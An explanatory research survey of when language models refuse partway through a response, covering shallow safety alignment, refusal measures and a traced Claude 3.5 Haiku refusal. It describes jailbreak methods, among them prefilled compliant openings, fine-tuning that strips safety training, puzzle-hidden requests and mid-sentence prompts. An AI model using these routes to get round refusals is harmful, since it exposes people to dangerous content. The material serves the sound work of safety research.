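# When within a response language models notice and correct harmful output

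## What happens when a language model writes a response, and what counts as noticing harm?

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. A refusal usually comes in the first words of the response, but a model may also write a sentence or two of harmful material and then break off, apologise or change course. The timing of this change matters because a reader may already have seen the harmful material. Such changes might occur only at the start of a response, mainly at the end of a clause or sentence, or at any point.

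### One token at a time

A token is the unit of text that a model produces in one step, such as a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the prompt and the response so far. In symbols, this is P( y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1) ), where x is the prompt and y(t) is the token at position t of the response. Software picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence, and runs the model again. This loop, called autoregressive generation, never deletes a token, so a model can correct itself only by writing more.

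The rule for picking a token also affects what the model does. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. With sampling, the model may therefore refuse a request on one run and answer the same request on the next. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, some 3,700 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, ten times each. They sorted the questions into those the model never refused, those it refused in one to five runs, and those it refused in six or more.

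Chat software wraps the user's words in a template of formatting tokens before passing them to the model. The template ends with the assistant header, which marks where the model's turn begins. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) measures depth as the number of tokens after that point. Depth 0 is immediately after the prompt, and at depth 100 the response already has 100 tokens.

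### How models learn to refuse

A base model, which has learned only to continue text, usually complies with harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two base models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B produced harmful output in 68.6% of cases and Gemma-7B in 85.4%. The safety-trained versions did so in 0% and 2.1% of cases.

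Developers produce this change in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model example responses, refusals among them, and adjust it to make each example more probable. The quantity that training reduces is a sum over positions,

loss = − Σ log P( y(t) | x, y(1), …, y(t−1) ),

so every token of an example contributes its own term, and the model learns what to write at a position only from the contexts that the examples contain.

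The other way is to train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes responses, a separate reward model trained on human comparisons scores them, and training pushes the model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparison without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In their standard forms, both methods attach the preference to a whole response and don't mark the token where a refusal should have begun. If nearly all the refusals in training come at the start of a response, the model gets little training in refusing partway through. This is one way to produce shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few predictions.

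### Three meanings of "noticing"

"Noticing harm" can mean that a model carried information about the harm, that it became more likely to refuse, or that it refused. Researchers measure these in different ways, and the results may not agree.

Recognition is information about harm that an observer can read from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token to make a prediction. Researchers usually read this information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from harmful and harmless prompts. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) score their probes by how often a harmful prompt ranks above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but does not show that the output depends on it.

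Refusal tendency is the probability that the model gives, at some position, to tokens that begin a refusal. A few tokens can stand in for the whole because refusals are so formulaic: in the tests by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Epifantsev and colleagues accordingly follow a single leading token, such as "I". Weng and colleagues compare a set R of refusal tokens with a set C of compliance tokens:

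score = log Σ exp(z) over R − log Σ exp(z) over C,

where z is the raw number that the model assigns to a token before converting it into a probability. The conversion divides every exp(z) by the same total, and this total cancels in the subtraction. At the model's last layer the score is therefore the logarithm of P(R)/P(C), which is zero when refusal and compliance are equally likely and positive when refusal is likelier. Both measures are rough. "I" can open a helpful answer too, and a refusal in mid-response may start with "However", which is common in harmless prose.

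A refusal is part of the response text, and its onset is the token position where the response begins to decline the request. Because tokens are sampled, a model that tends to refuse a request may not do so in every run. If refusal tokens have a probability of 0.3 at some position, about three runs in ten will begin to refuse there.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, give evidence that a model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it. When a model had obeyed a harmful instruction, its activations at the last token of the instruction were closer to those for harmful instructions it had refused. At the last token of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens, they were closer to those for requests it had accepted. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026),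 in *HARC*, found signs that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B can also recognize harm while writing a harmful response, sometimes when the request had not registered as harmful beforehand. A probe that detects harm at token 40 is therefore not evidence that the model was likely to stop there.

### The chance of refusal at each token

Let h(t) be the probability that a refusal begins at token t, given that none has begun before. Statisticians who study survival times call such a quantity a hazard. The share of responses still without a refusal after n tokens is the product

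S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

The three hypotheses about timing are claims about how h varies over a response. On the start-only hypothesis, h is high for the first token or first few tokens and close to zero afterwards. On the boundary hypothesis, h rises at the ends of clauses or sentences and stays low in between. On the uniform hypothesis, h is similar at every token.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a language model writes harmful text in sentences of exactly 20 tokens, with a 0.5 chance of turning to a refusal at the end of each sentence and no chance anywhere else. After 60 tokens it has passed three sentence ends, so 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of its responses contain no refusal. A model with the same chance h of refusing at every token leaves the same share if (1 − h)^60 = 0.125, which gives h of about 3.4%. A model that can refuse only at the first token also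 leaves 12.5% if its chance of refusing there is 87.5%. An experimenter who looks only at token 60 cannot tell which of these three models produced the data.

If the first sentence extends to 60 tokens, the boundary model passes one sentence end instead of three, and its unrefused share rises to 50%. The share stays at 12.5% for the uniform and start-only models.

| Share of responses with no refusal yet | After 10 tokens | After 30 tokens | After 60 tokens | After 60 tokens in one long sentence |
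|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-only | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Boundary | 100% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Uniform | 71% | 35% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The natural way to test the boundary hypothesis is to vary sentence length. Measurements early in the response can distinguish the start-only pattern from the uniform one. Real models may well combine the patterns, with a high chance of noticing harm at the start of a response and smaller rises at later sentence boundaries.

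Averaging over many prompts can also make refusals look confined to the start of responses when no single prompt behaves that way. Suppose half the prompts in a test have a 10% chance of refusal at every token and the other half have none. The pooled chance at the first token is 5%. By the 21st token, refusals have removed most of the first group, and the pooled chance among the remaining responses has dropped to about 1%. In the sorting by Epifantsev and colleagues, some questions were never refused and others were refused most of the time, which suggests that real test sets contain such mixtures. The content also changes as a response continues, so a chance of refusal that rises with depth may reflect more explicit harm rather than position.

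### Measures and their weaknesses

Hardly any experiment estimates h(t) token by token. Three cruder measures are common, and each hides part of the curve.

Refusal distance is the number of harmful tokens before refusal onset. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, count every token before the refusal phrase as harmful, though some may be harmless preamble. Responses without a refusal have no refusal distance, and an average that leaves them out is too low. In the 20-token example, a cut-off at 60 tokens gives an average distance of 31 among responses with a refusal, compared with 40 when there is no cut-off.

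To measure the refusal rate at depth d, Zhang and colleagues take the first d tokens of a harmful response that another model wrote (a prefill), let the model under test continue, and look for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. This method works well for measuring how refusal changes over hundreds of tokens, but poorly for changes within a sentence, because a 50-token window usually contains several sentence ends. In the invented example, the uniform model would refuse within such a window 82% of the time. The boundary model would refuse 75% of the time if the window contained two sentence ends and 87.5% if it contained three.

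Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which an attack obtains harmful output. It doesn't measure when a model refuses, and how a late refusal counts depends on how success is defined. Kim and colleagues count any harmfulness score above zero as a successful attack. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses a refusal score that counts a response as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" anywhere in up to 512 tokens. A response that gives a harmful paragraph and then apologises would be a successful attack by Kim's measure and a refusal by Arditi's. Partly to catch such cases, Arditi and colleagues add a separate safety score from a classifier that looks for harmful content.

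Matching stock phrases catches refusals that use those phrases but misses many others. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Quan, Hao and colleagues had people label 200 responses from 32 models to requests on a biosecurity test. A standard phrase list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly ones in indirect language, while GPT-4o as a judge agreed with the human labels on 94% of the responses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that, on a set of 50 harmful instructions, phrase matching caught 36% of refusals and a classifier model caught 84%. Some models barely use the stock phrases. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject or leaving information out.

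Some of these cases have no clear onset. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels an answer as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but omits everything a person could act on. This rule is sensible for labelling whole responses, but no token in such an answer marks where the refusal begins. Phrase lists may also miss more refusals that begin deeper in a response, because the lists are based on how refusals open a response, and a model that changes course mid-paragraph may use different words. If so, part of any measured fall in refusal with depth is due to the list.

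Judge models, which read a response and rate its harmfulness, handle varied wording better but still make errors, more often by calling safe text harmful. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge agreed with human raters on 90.8% of 500 responses; it flagged 43 safe ones as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the judge wrongly flagged five of 300 responses and missed no harmful ones, although a stricter alternative, ShieldGemma-9B, did not flag ten responses that the raters had counted as compliant. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared four judges against 6,642 human labels, reports the worst figures. On text from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge's score for ranking harmful responses above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks, where 0.5 is chance. These figures describe hard cases, because the sample held only responses that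 another judge had already flagged as harmful and so mostly excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right.

Phrase lists that miss refusals and judges that overstate harm both make models look less likely to refuse than they are. Kim and colleagues use Gemma-3-12B-IT to judge both whether a response contains a refusal and where the refusal starts. A judge can correctly detect a refusal but misplace its start, so measurements of refusal distance can also be wrong for this reason.

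## Why is refusal strongest at the start of a response?

The idea that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens comes from experiments that Qi and colleagues published in 2024. They compared the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that newer ones have since replaced. Later researchers have mostly accepted the pattern but disagree about its cause.

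### Where safety training changes the predictions

Qi and colleagues measured the difference between the two versions of a model with the KL divergence. If P is the safety-trained model's distribution over the next token v, and Q is the base model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) ).

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. For example, suppose we record only whether the next token begins a refusal. If the base model gives this a 2% chance and the safety-trained model gives it 98%, the divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.02) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.98), or about 3.7. If training raises the chance only from 2% to 3%, the divergence is about 0.002.

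The researchers generated a harmful answer to each of their 330 harmful instructions, using a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that no longer refused. They computed the divergence at every token of these answers and found that it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

The models' behaviour followed the same pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat, normally almost always safe on these instructions, produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases when it had to continue from the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer. The rate was 51.5% after 10 tokens, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens. The rate then levelled off, and after 40 harmful tokens the model still avoided harmful output 43% of the time. Safety training may not fully explain this,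 because even the base model did not comply every time.

A base model can also continue a refusal that someone else has started. When Qi and colleagues made the base Llama-2-7B begin with "I apologize", its harmful output fell from 68.6% to 14.4%. With "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. Training can exploit this as a shortcut. The probability of a harmful response is a product,

P(harmful response) = P(harmful first token) × P(the rest, given that first token),

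and training can bring the product to zero by reducing the first factor alone. The second factor, which governs what happens after a harmful opening, can stay at 1.

Experiments that undo safety training give more direct evidence than the divergence curves. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 100 harmful examples. Six update steps raised its harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. They then repeated this kind of training with a strong penalty on changes to its predictions for the first five tokens and a weak penalty on changes to the rest. Harmful output ended at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary training.

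### Young's account: training acts where harm is decided

Qi and colleagues suggested an informal explanation of why training includes so few late refusals. People who write example responses don't naturally write a harmful paragraph and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it has few chances to learn to recover from one.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, develops a related idea mathematically. Young assumes that training minimises

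λ × (expected harm) + KL(trained model‖base model),

where a harm score between 0 and 1 applies to the complete response, and λ sets how much harm counts against staying close to the base model.

Let H(t) be the expected harm score once the model has written t tokens, averaged over all the ways it might finish. H(0) is the average before the response begins, and at the last token H equals the actual score. Each token changes the expectation by D(t) = H(t) − H(t−1), so for a response of T tokens

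harm score = H(0) + D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T).

Given the tokens before t, the change D(t) averages zero because H(t−1) is already the average of H(t) over every possible next token. This makes H(t) a martingale, so the changes at different tokens are uncorrelated. Young defines the harm information at token t, I(t), as the average of D(t)². Because the changes are uncorrelated, the values of I(t) add up to the total variance of the harm score. The harm horizon is the smallest number of opening tokens that completely determines the score, so I(t) is zero beyond it.

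Training adjusts a model's parameters by following a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the adjustment. Young proves that token t contributes

G(t) = average of Cov( H(t), ∇ log P( y(t) | y(1), …, y(t−1) ) )

to the gradient of expected harm. The average runs over the possible earlier tokens, and the term after the comma is the parameter change that would make token y(t) more likely. If every candidate for the next token leads to the same expected harm, H(t) doesn't vary and the covariance is zero. Training then has no reason to prefer one candidate to another. More generally, the size of G(t) is at most a constant times the square root of I(t).

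Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 20% of the time, its first token shows whether it will comply, and a response is harmful exactly when the model complies. H, the probability of harm given the tokens so far, starts at 0.2. At the first token, it rises to 1 in 20% of responses and falls to 0 in the rest. The harm information at a token is the expected squared change in H, so it is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16 at token 1 and zero at every later token.

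Now suppose 30% of the complying responses later recover and end up harmless. Expected harm starts at 0.14. After token 1, it is 0.7 for a complying response and 0 for a refusal, so the information at token 1 is 0.2 × 0.56² + 0.8 × 0.14² = 0.0784. At the recovery point, expected harm in a complying response either rises from 0.7 to 1 or falls to 0, which adds 0.2 × (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.042. The two values sum to 0.1204, the variance of a score that is 1 in 14% of responses and 0 otherwise.

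The table extends the example to responses that recover but still count as partly or wholly harmful, and to a model that rarely complies.

| Invented case | Harm information at token 1 | At the recovery point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% comply, none recover | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 20% comply, 30% of these recover and score 0 | 0.0784 | 0.042 | 0.1204 |
| 20% comply, 30% of these recover and score 0.5 | 0.1156 | 0.0105 | 0.1261 |
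| 20% comply, 30% of these recover and score 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1% comply, 30% of these recover and score 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0021 | 0.0070 |

The last row illustrates the informal argument about RLHF with numbers. As the model learns to refuse at the first token, it complies less often, so the signal for learning to recover shrinks, here from 0.042 to 0.0021. A model that never recovers gets no such signal, however useful recovery would be, because H averages only over continuations that the model might write.

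### Is harm really settled early?

Young's result about the gradient is exact, but it explains shallow alignment only if the opening tokens determine the harm score. This is plausible for a short answer to a blunt request. In a long answer, the dangerous detail may come several paragraphs in, or the model may adopt a helpful tone and then supply nothing usable. The score then depends on later tokens, and by the same theorem, training can act on them.

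The incentive to recover also depends on how developers score partial harm. A reward model that scores a response as fully harmful once it contains any harmful material removes that incentive, as in the fourth row of the table, even though such strict scoring may look safer. Giving half credit to a response that stops partway leaves a weak incentive.

Young acknowledges that a reward model's harm horizon may differ from that of the real harm. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time, so a model could have a short horizon for some requests and a long one for others. The theory counts tokens, but harm depends on meaning. A model may commit to a harmful plan early and still have many ways to word it.

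### Lyu's account: predictable refusals teach little

Supervised fine-tuning uses no harm score and trains on every token of an example refusal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) explains why this training might still mainly change how the model predicts the first few tokens. A base model can already predict much of what follows "I cannot", so training on the later tokens changes it little.

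The size of this effect follows from the loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the training step pushes up that token's raw score with a strength of 1 − p. The push is 0.98 for an opening refusal token that the base model gives a probability of 2%, but only 0.01 for a later token that it gives 99%.

Lyu and colleagues use the term autoregressive consistency for a model's tendency to continue a response the way it began. Formally, they assume that for any small ε, there is a position after which the base model always gives the example's next token a probability above 1 − ε. Under this assumption, they prove that the gradient from each late token is at most roughly proportional to √ε, and that late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training. The proof covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The later tokens of the harmful responses in DPO's pairs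 are also predictable once the opening is in place, so the gradient that lowers their probability is small too.

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening in both kinds of response. It settled at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty in the proof. The researchers describe this as support for a "soft" version of their assumption, since 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible.

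The gap matters more than this suggests, because the theorem rules nothing out at ε = 0.5. It limits the squared sensitivity of the model's probabilities to changes in the raw scores to below 2ε, which is 1 in this case, and every distribution already meets that limit. A late token with a probability of 0.5 still receives about half the push of a surprising first token, and a refusal has many more late tokens than first ones. An average of 0.5 could also be a mixture of near-certain tokens, which contribute almost nothing to training, and uncertain ones, which contribute a good deal. The proof also assumes that the parameters move only a little. It supports a tendency for training to act early but doesn't show that training must stop there.

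The fine-tuning experiment by Qi and colleagues fits this tendency. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the loss and the gradient were largest at the first few tokens, where the safety-trained model gave the harmful text the lowest probability. That experiment removed refusals instead of teaching them, but the gradient depends on token probability in the same way in both cases.

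The two accounts predict different results when a training example opens with a standard refusal and then explains it in an unexpected way. According to Lyu and colleagues, supervised training should change the model at the unexpected words. In Young's setting, those words don't affect harm, so the reward doesn't train the model to produce them. Under both accounts, training could affect the model's behavior deep in a response if the examples or the reward made recovery matter there, and both papers propose training methods on this basis.

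### Bach's account: gradients that weaken along the response

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2025) argues that the left-to-right structure of language models is enough to weaken training at later positions. Each token is part of the context for every later prediction, so more terms of the loss affect how the model processes early tokens than late ones. The paper also argues that the training signal for late tokens is diluted as it passes through longer contexts.

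The dilution argument is the weakest part. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, applies the same number of layers at every position, and its attention mechanism connects each token directly to all earlier ones. Nothing in this design requires the gradient from a late token's own loss to shrink. The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position, but its evidence consists of KL divergences and token counts, which describe the trained model and not the gradients that produced it.

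On a set of harmful requests, the divergence between the base and safety-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later. This extends the pattern from 2024 to a newer model. Bach and colleagues counted "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they counted 45 over the first three positions and 35 from about the 15th position onwards, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless instructions.

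Bach and colleagues interpret the later tokens as a sign that training was incomplete, but the counts don't clearly support this. Probabilities sum to one, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and these become base-favored. The count is also highest at the start, where training supposedly worked best. Bach and colleagues explain the same measurement in two ways, attributing the early tokens to competition between the two models and the later ones to weak training. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The fall in the count on harmless instructions suggests that part of the pattern comes from chat training in general and has nothing to do with safety.

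### Can learning at the first token carry over to later ones?

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training that makes a refusal more likely at token 1 could also make it more likely at token 50, even if token 50 contributed nothing to the gradient.

Because the parameters are shared, the trained model may well differ from the base model beyond the harm horizon, but Young argues in an appendix that these differences are unrelated to harm. This can be tested by checking whether, after harmful text, the KL divergence is above zero while the probability of refusal tokens is about the same as in the base model. If both hold, a high divergence late in a response would not be evidence of deep alignment.

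The proof behind this claim gives it little support. It assumes that the opening has already determined the harm, so expected harm is constant from then on and can't correlate with anything. The proof can't rule out that shared parameters carry a tendency to refuse from the opening into the rest of the response. If they did, the trained model would sometimes recover, and the assumption would no longer hold.

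An experiment that Bach and colleagues designed for another purpose suggests that some ability to refuse survives a compliant opening, at least a short one. At each step while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they compared its raw token scores with the base model's and lowered the scores of tokens the base model favored, in proportion to the gap. When the response began with four supplied tokens of a compliant opening, this reduced successful attacks from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method only exaggerates differences that training has already made, so it should not have made the model so much safer if those differences had nothing to do with refusal. Four tokens is very early in a response, however, and the result is weak evidence about token 50.

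Models also differ widely in how well they resist a compliant opening. When Bach and colleagues supplied the whole opening instead of four tokens, the attack succeeded in 23.0% of cases on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 85.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B, 90.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1% on Qwen-3-8B. All four models generate text from left to right, so generation order alone cannot explain the differences. Differences in training are a more likely cause, though the experiment did not isolate them.

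Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. Kumar, Smith and Yadav's results in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suggest that this claim is too strong in practice. They kept the standard DPO loss but trained on easy examples before hard ones, in three stages. After each stage they updated the reference model, the normally fixed copy from which DPO measures change. In tests on three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, this extended the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. It also lowered the success rate of five kinds of attack by an average of 16.5 percentage points compared with standard DPO.

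The result doesn't contradict the theorem. DPO learns from stored pairs of responses, including complete harmful ones, while Young's model learns from its own output. Updating the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point than a fixed reference would. But both are ordinary training choices, and they evidently affect how deep the alignment goes.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a still flatter profile after training a model to reason about safety. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety prompts, but very low on general prompts. This contrast makes it less likely that training changed only the model's style. The result does not meet Young's test, which also requires measuring whether the model becomes more likely to refuse after harmful text has begun.

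### Early in the text or early in the process?

A model that writes from left to right chooses the first token of its response first, but a diffusion language model can choose tokens in a different order. It starts with a response made up entirely of blanks. At each step, it predicts a token for every blank and keeps some of these predictions, so a word near the end of the response may be among the first it keeps.

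In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, to compare the effects of position and step. Before the first step, they inserted a refusing or compliant sentence at different places in a 128-token response, then let the model fill in the rest. Because the timing of the insertion never varied, any difference between places reflects position alone.

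| Share of unsafe responses | No insertion | Inserted at the start | A quarter of the way in | Halfway | Three quarters of the way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained, compliant sentence | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, safety-trained, compliant sentence | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base, refusing sentence | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
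| Dream, base, refusing sentence | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that early choices strongly affect safety wherever they appear in the response, and more so at its start. The LLaDA results support this. Position matters much more in Dream, where a compliant sentence in the second half raised the share of unsafe responses only from 1.9% to 5.1%. One likely reason is that a late sentence leaves room for the model to write a refusal before it.

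To test the effect of timing, the researchers fixed a refusal word such as "sorry" at a chosen step if it was already the model's top prediction for some blank. In the base models, doing this in the earliest steps reduced unsafe responses, but after about step 8 it made little difference. By then the model has fixed more of the response, so a refusal word has less text left to influence. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the step number from the effect of how much text is already fixed.

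*A2D* (2025), an earlier study of diffusion models, found a similar pattern in the KL divergence. When tokens were followed in the order the models fixed them, the effect of safety training was strong in the first steps and weaker later. This fits Young's approach, which can track expected harm in whatever order the tokens are chosen. Harm information would then be highest at the steps that decide the answer, wherever those tokens appear in the response.

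These models often predicted refusal tokens while generating unsafe answers. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal token was the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions at some step, but the model fixed such a token in place in only 4.1% of them. The refusal signal lasted an average of 7.4 steps in unsafe answers and 21.3 in safe ones. The outcome depended on whether the signal lasted until the model fixed its choice.

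In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two left-to-right models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, state their decision before replying. Each model wrote a short assessment of what the user wanted, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", then its reply. Reinforcement learning changed the models' predictions mainly in this short deliberation. When the researchers forced the label to be "refuse", every reply was safe, even before training. The decisive label came some way after the first token of the output but before the whole reply, so the experiment does not show whether a decision to refuse would be as effective halfway through an answer.

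## Do refusals wait for the end of a sentence?

When a chat model starts a harmful answer and then refuses, the refusal often begins just after a full stop. The end of a sentence might trigger a new check for harm, or the timing might simply reflect grammar, since "I can't help with that" is a sentence and a new sentence usually starts after the previous one ends. Researchers at Anthropic carried out the most detailed study of such a refusal, examining a single response from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024.

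### One response from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked a model for help making a weapon and hid the weapon's name in a simple puzzle. The model wrote the weapon's name, gave one sentence of instructions and then declined to go on. When they asked directly, it refused from the first word.

To trace the causes, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million features. A feature is an internal unit that becomes active for a particular kind of text, such as mentions of weapons or the start of a sentence. They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to an output token. The graph describes the copy, so they tested the main findings from it by changing features in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.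 This case is one of those successes, so it can't show how common the mechanism is.

The graph suggests that the model wrote out the answer to the puzzle without first recognising that it named a weapon. Separate groups of features each supplied part of the name, and the model's activations never combined the parts into the idea of the weapon. The model even had about a 10% chance of misspelling the name. The complete word first appeared in the response, so the model could not recognise the request as harmful before then.

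The model could use the weapon's name as context from the next token onwards, but it still did not refuse. The two most relevant features for harmful requests were only about 30% and 10% as strong as they were on the direct request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the activations now represented the weapon, but not the user's wish to make one. Features for making the weapon became active only after the model had restated the request in its own words. The model could refuse immediately when the researchers activated one of these features on the weapon's name at ten times the strength it later reached. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of refusal to 6% at most.

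A full stop followed the name, so the model had already ended one sentence without refusing. Sentence ends may help refusals start, but they don't seem to be enough when the model has not connected the request with harm.

The chance of refusal then varied over the next few words:

| Point in the response | What the model was likely to do |
|---|---|
| After the weapon's name | Continue; the chance of refusal was negligible |
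| After a short phrase restating the request, ending in a comma | Continue; about a 5% chance of starting a direct refusal with "I" |
| After the next verb | Continue, but about 30% of completions turned away within the sentence |
| After the first specific detail | Continue until a comma or full stop |
| After the full stop | Decline |

The 5% figure is the chance of one particular next word, while the 30% figure is the share of completed responses in which the model followed the verb with a vague phrase and added a clause declining to be specific. These responses show that a refusal can begin before a sentence ends.

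Lindsey and colleagues examined each plausible alternative token after the model had written a specific detail and found that the model would very probably keep adding details until the clause or sentence ended. The timing of the refusal also depended on the prompt's wording. The model had only a 5% chance of refusing at the comma with the original prompt, but it was likely to refuse there when the prompt was varied slightly.

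### Why suppressing the "new sentence" features had opposite effects

After the full stop, the model began its refusal with "However". The graph showed that features for harmful requests combined with "new sentence" features, which are active at full stops, to promote this word. Another group of refusal features suppressed "However" and promoted "I", the usual start of a direct refusal.

The researchers then set the "new sentence" features to zero. The result depended on whether they froze the model's attention patterns, the weights that determine how much information each token draws from each earlier token. A model normally computes these patterns afresh at every layer, so changing a feature in one layer can alter the attention in later layers. Freezing keeps the patterns at their original values.

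When the patterns were frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly with "I", but it carried on with the harmful answer when the patterns could change.

The frozen patterns came from the unaltered run, in which the "new sentence" features were active, so freezing the patterns preserved whatever effect the sentence end had on the flow of information through the network. The intervention removed only the features' direct support for "However", and "I" replaced it. When the patterns could change, the same intervention also altered the flow of information, and the refusal disappeared.

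This suggests that the features directly affect how the model words a refusal, and act through attention to affect whether it refuses. They may help bring information about the harmful request to the first token of a new sentence. However, attribution graphs don't show how attention patterns form, and Lindsey and colleagues don't explain this part of the mechanism.

### Questions that stop in mid-sentence

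Kim and colleagues tested 210 harmful questions in seven categories on six open models: Gemma-3-4B and 27B, Qwen3-4B and 32B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They posed each question as a complete sentence and in versions that broke off mid-sentence in nine different ways. If models refuse only after a sentence ends, they should write more harmful text before refusing when the question is unfinished.

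Overall, 26.4% of responses to complete questions and 38.4% of responses to unfinished ones scored above zero, which the study counted as harmful. The judge's instructions describe scores up to 0.2 as "no harmful content". Counting only scores above 0.2 gives 22.5% and 35.6%, so the study's low threshold does not explain the difference.

The size of the effect depends on who or what judges the responses. For one kind of unfinished ending on the instruction-tuned Llama, the share of responses judged harmful rose from 32.9% to 63.3% with the study's main judge, from 24.8% to 47.1% with human raters, and from 5.7% to 18.1% with OpenAI's moderation tool. The same model's harmful share also rose, from 59.0% to 75.1%, on unfinished versions of 200 questions from XSTest, another safety test set.

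Refusals appeared more often after the sentence had ended than before, and the refusal distance was longer for unfinished questions. The first result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most of a response usually comes after its first sentence. Suppose the first sentence is 20 tokens long, the response can run to 200, and the model has a constant 1% chance of starting a refusal at each token. About 79% of its refusals would come after the first sentence, even though the sentence end had no effect. A better comparison would estimate the chance of refusal at each token.

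The longer refusal distance is more informative, but it could also have another cause. An unfinished question may make a model more inclined to answer, which would delay its refusal regardless of where its sentences end.

*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), an earlier workshop version of the study, reported how often harmful text led to a refusal. The table shows its results for the stronger of two unfinished endings, with the last column calculated from the other two.

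| Model | Harmful with no refusal | Harmful, then refused | Share of harmful responses that turned to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 26% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 32% | 21% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 70% | 3% | 4% |

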